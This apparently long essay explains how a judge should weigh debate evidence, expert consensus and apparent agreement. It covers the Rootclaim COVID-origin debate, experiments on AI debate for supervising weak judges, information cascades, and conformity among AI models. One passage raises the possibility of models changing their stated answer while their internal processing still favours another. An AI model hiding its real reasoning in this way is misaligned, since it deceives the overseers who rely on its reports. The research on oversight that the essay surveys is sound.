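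Answers can be too broad as well. "It came from animals" covers both an outbreak that began at this market and one that began elsewhere, and evidence about the market bears on them differently. In a comment on *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), Michael Weissman, who published an analysis favouring a leak, explains that he divides the animal hypothesis this way. The post itself, on a statistics blog, expresses doubt that Bayesian inference is the right approach to such a question.

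Miller's most extreme figure, roughly 10²⁵ to 1 against a leak, came from a slide that multiplied some twenty steps together. That calculation is valid only if the steps are independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose an odd version of a certain genetic sequence, and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add a further oddity at its start. Multiplying gives a 1 in 200 chance of both. But a team that wanted to test unusual sequences might well do both, so the second oddity is hardly surprising once the first is known. Ignoring such links over many steps can make a leak look far less likely than the evidence warrants.

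Recording the ratios separately also makes a verdict easier to revise. An influential 2022 paper in *Science* concluded that the virus probably entered the human population twice, which Miller used as evidence for an animal origin. According to Econ Journal Watch's *Michael Weissman on Lab Leak and Science*, the paper contains an error, and correcting it makes a single introduction more likely. Both judges had given this item a ratio of 1, so the correction does not change their totals.

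### The complaint about averaging

Wilf did not accept the verdict. Rootclaim had moderated its figures to allow for mistakes in its own analysis. For example, Wilf could have argued that the virus's most unusual genetic feature had a one-in-a-million chance of arising naturally, but he counted it as 20 to 1. He said Miller had made no such allowance. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that when the judges couldn't decide between the sides, "their result was some average of the two", which favoured whoever had given the more extreme numbers.

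Averaging the two sides' estimates rewards debaters who exaggerate and penalises any who allow for their own mistakes. Suppose one side says that a piece of evidence favours its answer by 10,000 to 1, and the other says that it favours the opposite answer by 3 to 1. A judge who can't tell who is right might take the geometric mean, the usual way to average ratios. This is the square root of 10,000 ÷ 3, or about 58 to 1 for the side with the extreme figure. The judge becomes almost certain without having learned anything about the evidence. If the extreme side had claimed a million to 1, the average would have been about 577 to 1.

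The judges' published figures only partly support this complaint. For the market, the geometric mean of the figures Alexander lists for Miller and Wilf is about 89 to 1, but the judges chose 2,000 and 1,000. For the unusual genetic feature, they used 20 and 25, close to what Wilf had proposed. Wilf's complaint is stronger here, since they took his cautious figure at face value.

Van Treuren's figures did fall near the midpoint between Miller's and Wilf's on three smaller items: the exact sequence of the genetic feature, whether the laboratory had a suitable virus to start from, and whether it had the tools to engineer that virus. On the last of these, Miller's figure was 100 to 1, Wilf's was 1 to 1, and van Treuren's was 10 to 1, exactly the geometric mean of the two. This pattern doesn't prove he averaged, because a judge can reach a middle figure for good reasons. Using Wilf's figures for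 all three items would change van Treuren's total to about 26 to 1 in favour of a leak. Stansifer's figures show no such pattern, and the same substitution would leave his total strongly in favour of animals.

A more direct reply is that both judges said the calculation only supplemented their reasoning, and each had spent thousands of words on the evidence itself. Miller also wasn't alone in mentioning enormous odds. Alexander explains in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Wilf had cited odds of 700 million to 1 for a leak during the debate, to show what his case would imply with no allowance for human error. Miller made his slide to mock that number. Alexander apologised to Miller for comparing his unadjusted figures with Wilf's adjusted ones, which made only Miller look unreasonable.

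Wilf was right, though, that extreme ratios need a discount for the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. He gave the example of a prosecutor who says a DNA match has a one-in-a-billion chance of being a coincidence. If laboratories report a false match once in 1,000 cases, the evidence counts for only about 1,000 to 1, because a lab error is far more likely than a coincidence. The same reasoning limits the market evidence. If a judge thinks there is a 1% chance that the market would draw early cases whatever the origin, that evidence can't count for more than about 100 to 1.

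A judge can discount an argument too heavily. Alexander imagines a hundred ways in which the sun might fail to rise tomorrow. If a judge were only 99% sure that each one won't happen, and treated them as independent, the judge would give the sunrise a 37% chance. The right discount depends on how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong, and there is almost no record of this for the origin of a pandemic. But the judge should apply the discount to both sides. If one debater has already discounted a figure, the judge needs to know that before comparing it with the other debater's.

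When a judge still can't choose between two figures, it is better to run the calculation with each than to average them. The disagreement matters only if the verdict changes, in which case the judge should investigate the disputed claim or leave the question open. If there is no time to investigate, a judge who starts at even odds and thinks each debater equally likely to be right could average the probabilities instead of the ratios. In the invented example, these are 99.99% and 25%, which average to about 62%. Raising the 10,000 to a million would barely change that average.

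Even careful estimates varied. Four people with no stake in the outcome worked through the evidence: the two judges and two viewers, Alexander and Daniel Filan. Their totals ranged from 17 to 1 to 1,300 to 1, all in favor of an animal origin. The spread didn't change the verdict here, but on a closer question it easily could. Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in his method and see whether they independently reach similar answers. Wilf doubted that this would persuade a wide audience, but it would still be a useful test of whether the numbers come from the evidence or from the person choosing them.

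### Claims to check and testimony to summarise

Van Treuren and Stansifer spent most of their 100 hours checking what they had heard. AI judges often don't, and this seems to affect whether debate helps them. Elasky and colleagues compared proposer-critic debate with consultancy by giving five pairs of models 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check.

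The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, and has a maximum of 1. They chose it because a judge can look accurate by approving every answer. A judge that always agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in the three pairs where it beat consultancy. The gain came mainly from judges endorsing 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, while rejecting about as many right ones as before. Critics helped by supplying something specific, such as an input that would make the program fail.

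These were the pairs in which the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. A checked claim deserves more weight. If a critic objects to 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of right ones, an objection alone has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the solution being wrong. If the critic also gives an input that makes the program fail, and the judge confirms the failure by tracing the input through the code, the judge knows the solution is wrong.

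In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added olympiad-style mathematics problems for three of the pairs. They also compared debate with simpler arrangements, in which the judge saw only the solution, or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. The table gives the judges' scores.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
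|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
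| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Rebuttals added almost nothing. In every row, the critic's opening statement did about as well as the full debate, or better. This makes sense when the judge has to decide whether a program works, because one good counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. The result is weaker evidence about disputes like the one over COVID, where much of the argument was about how to answer the other side's evidence.

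Debate clearly helped in four of the eight rows when compared with showing the judge the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues count five successes, including two of the three rows in mathematics, because they compare debate with showing the judge a solution and its author's defence. In mathematics, all three judges did worse when they heard that defence than when they saw only the solution. For the gpt-oss pair, debate only brought the judge back to its level with no arguments, and the weakest judge did better without any arguments.

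The judges may also have checked less than their success suggests. In the three pairs for which the researchers report it, judges performed much worse when the critic was wrong. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Some of that fall is expected because questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, but the researchers also suspect that judges were largely approving whatever the critic said, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. If so, much of the benefit came from having a good critic, and judges would have had little protection against a bad one.

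Julian Michael, who led one of the earlier hidden-story experiments, raised two objections in the discussion of these results. He worried that macro-F1 favours debate because judges agree too readily with a lone adviser. The researchers replied that plain accuracy also rose significantly in the same five rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. He also objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer isn't an opponent, so the method is closer to an assisted grader than to a debate. The researchers accepted that it is not adversarial. The experiment therefore shows that an honest, capable critic can help a weak judge, but not that the judge could withstand a critic who was trying to win.

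Before relying on such a judge, a supervisor can use questions with known answers to test whether the critic spots errors better than the judge does, and whether the judge rejects the critic's false objections. A critic from a different model family might also help, since every judge in these experiments came from the same developer as its critic and may have shared its blind spots.

### When a few checks do harm

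A judge who can check claims also needs to pick the right ones to check. In April 2026, one researcher wrote descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, each argued for a different answer. The judge couldn't read the descriptions but could submit a limited number of claims to a fact-checker, another copy of the same model. The fact-checker was supposed to answer "yes" if the description supported a claim, "no" if it contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise.

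With no fact-checks, a judge of the same size as the debaters sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of 318 debates. This rate was 8.8% with one check, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. With twenty checks the judge made no mistakes, but there were only 39 such debates. A much smaller judge sided with the dishonest debater in 18.6% of debates without checks, 26.1% with two checks and 23.0% with five.

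The researcher read the debates that judges had decided correctly without fact-checks but wrongly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the fact-checker had rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether a description stated that a government body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description included the payment but nothing about whether it was disputed. The fact-checker answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", and the judge held this against the honest debater.

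About 80% of the smaller judge's cases had a different cause. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, confirmed it, and concluded that this debater had the better argument. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. The dishonest side could truthfully say that the country had lost its supply of tin. But the loss was also part of the honest side's account, in which it forced the country to develop iron. The statement therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, and confirming it should not have changed the judge's view of which side was right.

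The fact-checker's errors come partly from flaws in the experiment, and a better experiment would remove many of them. The confusion of truth with relevance is harder to remove, and people make the same mistake. This is why the procedure has the judge find the decisive claims before checking them. A judge with two checks should use them on disputed claims that are much less likely to be true under one answer than another. Splitting a compound claim into parts also helps, so that doubt about whether a payment was made "without dispute" doesn't lead the judge to reject the true claim that it was made.

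### What rhetoric is worth

Debaters can also sway a judge without adding evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using detective puzzles whose culprits were known. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four devices: putting a favourable point first to influence how the judge read the rest, adding length, committing logical fallacies, or using professional jargon. They helped the culprit's accuser in some debates and the innocent suspect's accuser in others, so they could separate the effect of the devices from the effect of being right.

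Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimated effects of individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. Too few people saw each device for any single effect to be statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the devices worked as a group but not which ones worked.

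For a judge who would otherwise be at 50%, a shift of 8.6 points equals a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. That is much weaker than good evidence but enough to decide a close case. The figure may be too high for ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may have been legitimate. But nobody had tailored the devices to the reader, and a model trained to win verdicts might find more effective ones.

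Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as a substantial effect of speaking order. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

Recognising a device seemed to offer some protection. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have named the side they had already rejected. Among those who explained their decisions, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Physical evidence may have been more decisive in these puzzles, or better reasoners may have looked for it.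 The researchers suggest giving judges a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. They haven't tested one on AI debates, but listing the claims in plain words before weighing them would at least remove jargon and extra length.

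## How much the agreement of other people should count

After weighing the arguments, a judge may learn that other people disagree. For example, someone might conclude from a debate that a drug is safe, then hear that most pharmacologists who have studied it think it causes heart attacks.

A judge who is less accurate than the majority of experts will usually get more questions right by adopting the majority's answer. Suppose the judge is right on 60% of questions with two possible answers, the majority of experts is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions, the judge and the experts disagree on 42, and the experts are right on 36 of those and wrong on six. A judge who always adopts the experts' answer gets 90 right. To do better, the judge would have to overrule the experts on more of those six questions than of the 36.

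In its strong form, epistemic modesty means that judges give their own opinion no more weight than that of any equally able and well-informed person, and much less than an expert's. Suppose two equally good doctors read the same scan, and one puts the chance of a fracture at 80% and the other at 40%. An outsider who can't read scans should settle on about 60%. Defenders of modesty say the doctors should too, because each can say that the other has missed something, and neither has a better claim to be believed.

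Modesty also guards against objections that look decisive to a beginner. After one economics course, a student may think supply and demand refute the case for the minimum wage. Economists all know that argument and still disagree about the policy, so they have probably considered something the student hasn't.

### Asking a jury what the experts think

American courts have to decide how far to defer to experts whenever a lawsuit depends on science. In a jury trial, the jurors have the role that the judge has in a debate, while a trial judge presides and decides what they may hear. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, federal trial judges have had to assess whether expert testimony is reliable before the jury hears it.

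In *The Consensus Rule*, the law professor Cheng (2022) argues that neither trial judges nor jurors can do what *Daubert* requires of them. Courts call experts because jurors don't understand the subject, and then ask the jurors to choose between the experts. Cheng cites experiments in which judges admitted expert evidence at the same rate whether or not the underlying study was valid. Mock jurors noticed a missing control group but overlooked subtler problems, such as staff knowing which participants had received the treatment. In 1996, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of testimony by a former chief of cardiology, who linked a nicotine patch to a heart attack. Richard Posner, a former law professor, wrote the opinion, and Cheng finds it bizarre that a lawyer should correct a cardiologist about hearts.

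His remedy is for the court to ask whether the relevant scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, rather than whether it does. If the community believes it, the jury would have to treat the fact as established. Experts would still testify, but mainly about what their field thinks. This would help because each side can hire whichever expert suits it, so even if 95 of 100 specialists hold one view, the jury may see one witness for it and one against.

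The rule covers only facts. Scientists would establish whether people are warming the climate, and citizens would decide whether preventing that warming is worth the cost. If a field has no consensus, the jury decides as it does now, although Cheng thinks it should pick one of the existing schools of thought instead of inventing its own. He also says that when experts are divided, the legal system "cannot do much better than a coin flip". The hidden-story experiments give some reason to doubt this, since judges there did far better than chance after hearing two well-informed opponents. However, those judges could rely on verified quotations, and jurors often have nothing comparable.

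The sociologist Evans (2022), in a reply also called *The Consensus Rule*, agrees that courts should start from what a field collectively believes, but he doubts that jurors can find out what that is. The amount of agreement depends on how a claim is worded, because more scientists will accept that a chemical is associated with a disease than that it causes the disease. Two disciplines may each reach a consensus that contradicts the other's. People with practical experience may also know things that researchers don't. Under such a rule, witnesses would argue about what scientists believe instead of what the chemical does. Jurors would fall back on their everyday sense of who seems trustworthy, which Cheng himself considers a poor way to choose between experts.

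Evans would therefore have the trial judge hold a hearing on the consensus before the trial. If agreement is strong, as it is about DNA identification, the judge would tell jurors to accept what the experts agree on, though a party could still argue that the laboratory had contaminated the sample. Fingerprints are harder because examiners vouch for the method, while academic critics say that nobody has established its reliability. In that case, the judge would describe to jurors what each side believes.

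Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024) develop this proposal in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*. They expect trial judges to get better at recognising consensus by hearing many such disputes, whereas most jurors would be facing their first. They also answer a lawyer who complained that Cheng's rule would reduce science to polling, with endless argument over whether to poll cardiologists or epidemiologists. They think arguments about whom to poll would be no more endless than arguments about the science, and that a party could still challenge a consensus that rested on suspect data.

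Allowing such challenges makes the rule safer but less simple, because the trial judge still has to assess some of the science to decide whether the data are suspect. This is a smaller job than settling the whole question, much as checking one disputed step is easier than checking a whole proof.

### Experts who have no reason to correct themselves

*Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues against modesty more broadly. Yudkowsky argues that a group's opinion is reliable only when people who know better have both a reason and the power to correct it. An investor who can tell that a share is too cheap will buy it, which raises the price. Nobody could make a similar profit from knowing that the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, and the bank's officials didn't suffer for the mistake. Yudkowsky sided with economists who criticised the bank, and he thinks Japan's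 growth after the policy changed in 2013 proved them right.

His other well-known example is about his partner's winter depression, which a standard light box had not relieved. He could not find any study of much brighter light, so he filled their home with bulbs, and the treatment seemed to work.

Defenders of modesty reply that anyone can list occasions when an outsider was right. A fair test would also count the occasions when outsiders were just as confident but wrong, which are probably more common. Showing that experts are biased isn't enough either, because the outsider may share the bias and know less. Politics may distort what economists believe about wages, but it distorts amateurs' beliefs too.

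Yudkowsky's examples also involve less defiance of experts than they seem to. On Japan, he chose one group of economists over another. With the light bulbs, he ran a cheap test whose result he could see for himself, and he didn't need to believe beforehand that any expert was wrong.

Despite these replies, his point about incentives still holds in a narrower form. If nobody would gain by correcting an error, the judge has a reason to trust the consensus less. The judge still needs a separate reason to trust their own answer more. A judge who would have given the experts a 90% chance of being right might lower that to 75% and still have no argument for the other side.

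### Ten opinions, or one opinion repeated

How people came to agree matters at least as much as how many agree. Suppose ten people are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. Each person's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, because that person is 70% likely to give an answer if it is right and 30% likely if it is wrong. If all ten give the same answer and none has influenced another, the judge multiplies the ten ratios together. Starting from even odds, this gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 that the answer is right.

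Now suppose nine of the ten copied the first. Their answers would have matched the first person's whether it was right or wrong, so they add no evidence, and the odds are 7 to 3. If the judge has independently reached the opposite answer and is also right 70% of the time, the two opinions cancel out, leaving even odds. If all ten had answered independently, the judge's opinion would lower the odds only to about 2,050 to 1.

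The judge rarely knows for certain whether people copied. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all ten worked independently and a 10% chance that nine copied the first. The odds that their shared answer is right are then only about 3 to 1. Ten independent people of this ability would all agree on fewer than 3% of questions, whereas people who copy always agree, so their unanimity raises the probability of copying from 10% to about 80%. Even if the initial probability of copying were only 1%, the odds would be about 12 to 1, far below the 4,800 to 1 for ten people known to be independent.

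Unanimity is suspicious when the questions are hard. If each person were right 99% of the time, ten independent people would all agree on about 90% of questions, so unanimity would hardly be suspicious.

Wholesale copying does happen. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes a survey of blogs that deny climate change, in which more than 80% relied on a single primary source. That source was a person who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had never done any relevant research. A reader who treated each blog as a separate opinion would count this one person's opinion dozens of times.

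### Followers who add something

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman explained when an additional believer counts as evidence. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who hears the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing that the followers share it, however many there are.

The guru's followers would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Followers who check their leader's work imperfectly might agree 90% of the time when the leader is right and 60% when the leader is wrong, which gives each follower's agreement a ratio of 1.5. If the leader is right 70% of the time and nine such followers agree after separate checks, the odds that the leader is right are about 90 to 1. That is much stronger evidence than one opinion alone, though much weaker than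 ten independent opinions.

David Coady objected in 2006 that even followers who never check a leader's opinions may have chosen the leader well. If nine people all consult the same weather forecaster because they have compared forecasts with the weather, their choice is evidence that the forecaster is good. Jennifer Lackey added in 2013 that people who rely on others usually watch for signs that the source is unreliable. Unlike the guru's followers, someone this alert would stop believing the source after a few obvious blunders.

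Both replies are right about many followers, and Goldman's ratio can account for them. A judge therefore needs to know why people follow a source before giving their agreement no weight. But people can also copy their choice of source. If the nine people all picked their forecaster from the same newspaper ranking, the judge has evidence from only one ranking rather than nine separate comparisons.

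### How sensible people end up following two others

People can stop adding information even if they aren't devoted followers. In an information cascade, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992, each person follows earlier choices because that gives them the best chance of being right.

An experimenter secretly picks one of two urns with equal probability. The red urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the blue urn holds two blue balls and one red. People take turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it is. A red ball is twice as likely to be drawn from the red urn as from the blue one, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2 for the red urn.

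1. Ann draws a red ball and announces the red urn. Everyone can infer what she drew.
2. Ben also draws red and announces the red urn. If he had drawn blue, the evidence would have been balanced and he would have gone by his own ball, so everyone can infer his draw too. The odds are now 4 to 1 for the red urn.
3. Cara draws blue, which lowers the odds to 2 to 1. Red is still her best guess, so she announces it. She would have done the same with a red ball, and nobody can tell which she drew.
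4. Dev knows that Cara's announcement reveals nothing. He has the same evidence as she had, plus his own ball, so he announces red whatever he draws. Everyone after him does likewise.

After 100 announcements of "red", the public evidence is still only two balls. Nobody has made a mistake, since Cara would be right twice as often by following Ann and Ben as by trusting her own ball. But the group picks the wrong urn one time in five, whereas people who could see all 100 balls would be wrong less than one time in 1,000.

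Cascades are also fragile, because one piece of openly shared evidence can undo a consensus of 100 people. If someone late in the sequence showed everyone a blue ball, the public odds would fall to 2 to 1. The next person to draw blue would then face balanced evidence and could announce the blue urn.

Anderson and Holt tested this in a laboratory in 1997, with urns of this kind and payment for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early announcements made it rational to follow them. Some people still went by their own ball when the announcements outweighed it. People who do this are somewhat less accurate themselves, but they provide new evidence to everyone after them.

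Onlookers often fail to allow for this process. In experiments reported by Richardson, Davis and Keil in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, participants saw several people all infer the same colour. Participants trusted the unanimous answer as much when the people had heard one another as when each had answered privately. When participants compared the two arrangements directly, 35% to 40% defended private answers as more informative, 35% to 40% defended answers given in hearing of the others, and the rest saw no difference.

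Richardson and colleagues think that experiments with coloured balls may give participants too little reason to suspect that someone who has just drawn a red ball would say "blue" because of an earlier speaker. Influence is easier to imagine in their own scenario, in which five teammates choose between two model aeroplanes. Four privately prefer the blue design, but a very popular teammate prefers the yellow one and votes first. The results suggest that people realise status and earlier votes can lead someone to say something they don't believe. Participants' trust in the public vote depended on how well they thought it reflected private opinions.

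### Whether people notice a shared source

The copying in a cascade is hidden, but Yousif and colleagues made it visible in an experiment. They had 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. Two groups read four articles predicting that the economy would keep improving and one predicting that it wouldn't. The four optimistic articles cited four different experts for one group and the same expert for the other. A comparison group read one article on each side.

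Readers were 15 points more confident in the optimistic answer than that group, on a 100-point scale, when the articles cited four experts, and 13 points more confident when the articles cited one expert four times. If each expert is right 70% of the time, four experts against one should give odds of about 13 to 1, while one against one should leave the reader undecided. Readers treated the two cases almost alike, although most could remember which experts the articles had named.

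The result was much the same with student essays about a Swedish tax. Every essay in favour gave the same six facts, and readers knew that the students had no expertise of their own. In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether agreement was more believable when articles had different sources or when they shared one. Half chose different sources. Reading articles with different sources then raised these people's confidence 20 points above the comparison group's, while reading articles with a shared source raised it 14 points above. The six-point gap wasn't statistically significant, but the comparison involved only 79 people, so they may well have discounted the repeated source a little.

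People were much better at discounting repetition in a story about a bear on a school campus. Four reports from different witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while four reports of one witness's story raised it by only 4. Repeating one witness's story obviously doesn't add another witness. When four journalists quote the same economist, a reader might reasonably think they chose her because she was the best expert available, which is Coady's reply to Goldman. But one journalist may have taken her name from another, so this can't justify treating her almost like four experts.

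*Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2022) investigated another explanation. People often share an article that supports what they already think. If the article didn't shape their opinion, it hardly matters whether others shared the same one. The researchers showed people groups of four tweets about claims such as "narcissists are more politically engaged". In two experiments, it made no difference whether the tweets pointed to one source or four. In a third, the tweets' writers said that reading the source had formed their opinion, and the number of sources then had a small effect. Even this effect is puzzling, because when the tweets opposed a claim, people seemed to shift their opinion further if the source was shared, the opposite of what we would expect if they gave independent sources more weight.

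Clearer information sometimes helps. Alister and colleagues describe another team's study, in which tweets about a fictitious election cited either one polling company or four. People in that study did give more weight to the four companies. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), an article about that team's research, reports that the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had used evidence.

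Longer exposure may help too. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten posts on one side of a debate about genetically modified crops. When people had seen only a few posts, it hardly mattered whether the posts cited one expert or several. As the posts accumulated, confidence levelled off if they all cited the same expert but kept rising if they cited different ones. The pattern was the same for both sides of the debate. But most people may still not make the distinction reliably. Connor Desai and colleagues also describe an experiment in which only 23% of participants consistently preferred independent agreement.

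A judge should list where each person got their opinion, rather than rely on noticing shared sources while reading. The list takes little time to make, and it lets other people check how many separate sources are behind the apparent agreement.

### People who heard the same arguments

Agreement can also mislead when people haven't copied each other. Suppose ten people read the same debate in separate rooms and reach the same verdict. They assessed it independently, but from the same evidence. A judge who has already read the debate and updated on its arguments would be counting those arguments again if they treated the ten verdicts as ten new pieces of evidence. For that judge, the verdicts are evidence only about how well they assessed the arguments.

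Agreement among readers can add little evidence. Suppose the arguments, properly assessed, favour the right answer in 80% of debates and the wrong one in the other 20%, perhaps because the honest debater overlooked something. Suppose also that readers assess the arguments properly five times in six. A single reader is then right 70% of the time, as in the earlier example. If a second reader agrees, the probability that they are right rises to about 78%. If ten readers agree, it is about 80%, and more readers can't raise it further because they can't supply a fact that both debaters left out.

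Disagreement should move the judge much more than agreement here. If the judge is 70% sure of an answer and nine other readers separately reach the opposite one, the judge has almost certainly misread the debate. The probability of the judge's answer falls by fifty points, to 20%, whereas agreement from those readers could have raised it by only ten.

The weight a reader's opinion deserves also depends on what the reader and the judge already know. If one of the ten once worked on supercomputers, her verdict on the Frontier debate draws on evidence from outside the transcript and deserves extra weight. If the judge has personally confirmed that a program fails on a certain input, learning that nine people found the critic persuasive adds almost nothing.

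Another kind of double counting occurs when people's reports already include deference to others. Suppose three judges privately put the probability that an answer is correct at 80%, 40% and 40%. They speak in that order, and each reports the average of their own estimate and the reports they have already heard, so the reports are 80%, 60% and 60%. Averaging these reports gives 67%, while averaging the private estimates gives 53%. The first judge's estimate gets two-thirds of the weight in the 67% figure and the last judge's only a ninth, even though the three reports were weighted equally.

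In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) describes the same problem in communities where people form many of their opinions by deferring to one another. Nobody can tell how many times a view arose independently, and if the people who started it change their minds, the news may take a long time to reach everyone who relied on them. Cotton-Barratt still accepts deferring, since nobody can master every subject, but he prefers that a group defer openly to one source, such as an expert report, so that everyone can see what the group's agreement is based on.

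### Questions to ask before deferring

These questions help a judge decide how much other people's agreement is worth.

1. *Is the dispute about a fact?* Experts on a drug know more than the judge about its side effects, but not about how much risk a patient should accept.
2. *What do the others know that the judge doesn't?* They may have data, training or experience that never came up in the debate. If they only read the same transcript, their agreement can do no more than confirm the judge's reading of it.
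3. *How many separate origins does the opinion have?* Count each study, witness or investigation once. Then add something for followers who checked it and would have objected to a mistake.
4. *Would a person who disagreed have said so?* A vote taken aloud after the boss has spoken reveals less than a secret one. Some people also go along with a decision because it is somebody else's to make, without believing that it is correct.
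5. *Have the experts considered the argument that persuaded the judge?* If they know it and have answered it, the judge should usually give way. If it seems to be new, the judge can show it to a few of them and see whether they change their minds.
6. *Would anyone gain by correcting the group if it were wrong?* If not, the judge should be less confident in the consensus, but still needs evidence before adopting the opposite answer.

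A lay judge should defer to trained people who have examined the question in several independent ways, have heard the objection and would lose something by being wrong. The judge's own reading can reasonably outweigh a large majority whose members all repeat one source, particularly if the judge has checked that source and found a mistake. In cases between these two, the judge can estimate how many independent opinions the majority represents and multiply together one likelihood ratio for each.

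A judge can act on the experts' answer while keeping an independent impression, and can tell the experts which argument counts against it. If everyone reported only the consensus, nobody would contribute new evidence, and an error could last indefinitely.

The judge should therefore report both beliefs and explain why they differ. Suppose a judge finishes the Frontier debate 70% sure that the machine was exascale. Nine colleagues who haven't read the debate all say that it was petascale, but eight of them heard this from the ninth, whom the judge considers equally reliable. The judge counts them as one opinion and ends at 50%. The report should give 70% as the independent impression, 50% as the all-things-considered belief, and the ninth colleague as the source of the change. Anyone deciding on this report alone should use the 50%, but anyone combining it with other judges' reports should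 use the 70% to avoid counting the ninth colleague more than once.

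## When AI systems that argue with one another come to agree

Five AI models discuss whether Frontier was an exascale or a petascale computer. At first three answer exascale and two answer petascale, but after one round of discussion all five answer exascale. If each model is right 70% of the time and their first answers were independent, the three-to-two split favours exascale by 7 to 3. Five independent answers of exascale would favour it by about 69 to 1. The judge should choose between these figures based on why the two models switched.

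Another model may have given them a good reason, such as a published speed test. They may have conformed, adopting the majority's answer because it was the majority's. They may have had second thoughts, and would have switched even without seeing anyone else's answer. Or they may have changed only the answer they state, while their internal processing still leads to petascale. A good reason gives the judge something to check. Second thoughts can make an answer more accurate, but that improvement doesn't come from the discussion. Conformity leaves the evidence at 7 to 3, as in an information cascade among people.

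The final answers look the same in all these cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers vary what the models see before they answer again, question each model privately, or inspect the models' internal activity.

### Second thoughts

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, starting each time from its original answer.

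| What each copy saw | Answers changed | Accuracy of single copies on disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority vote on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any revision | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Nothing from the other copies | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

More than a third of the answers changed when the copies reconsidered alone. When copies changed an answer after seeing other copies' answers, 55% of the time they also changed it when alone, though not always to the same answer. In a transcript of the discussion, these changes would look like persuasion or conformity. The share of answers that changed without any peers ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so a judge needs to know how unstable a model is before concluding much from a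 changed answer.

Reading the others' reasoning made individual copies more accurate but did not improve their majority vote. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others, while using 57% more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A copy that switches to the right answer improves the vote only if the switch changes which answer wins. The result covers one round among copies of one model, and a group of different models might gain more.

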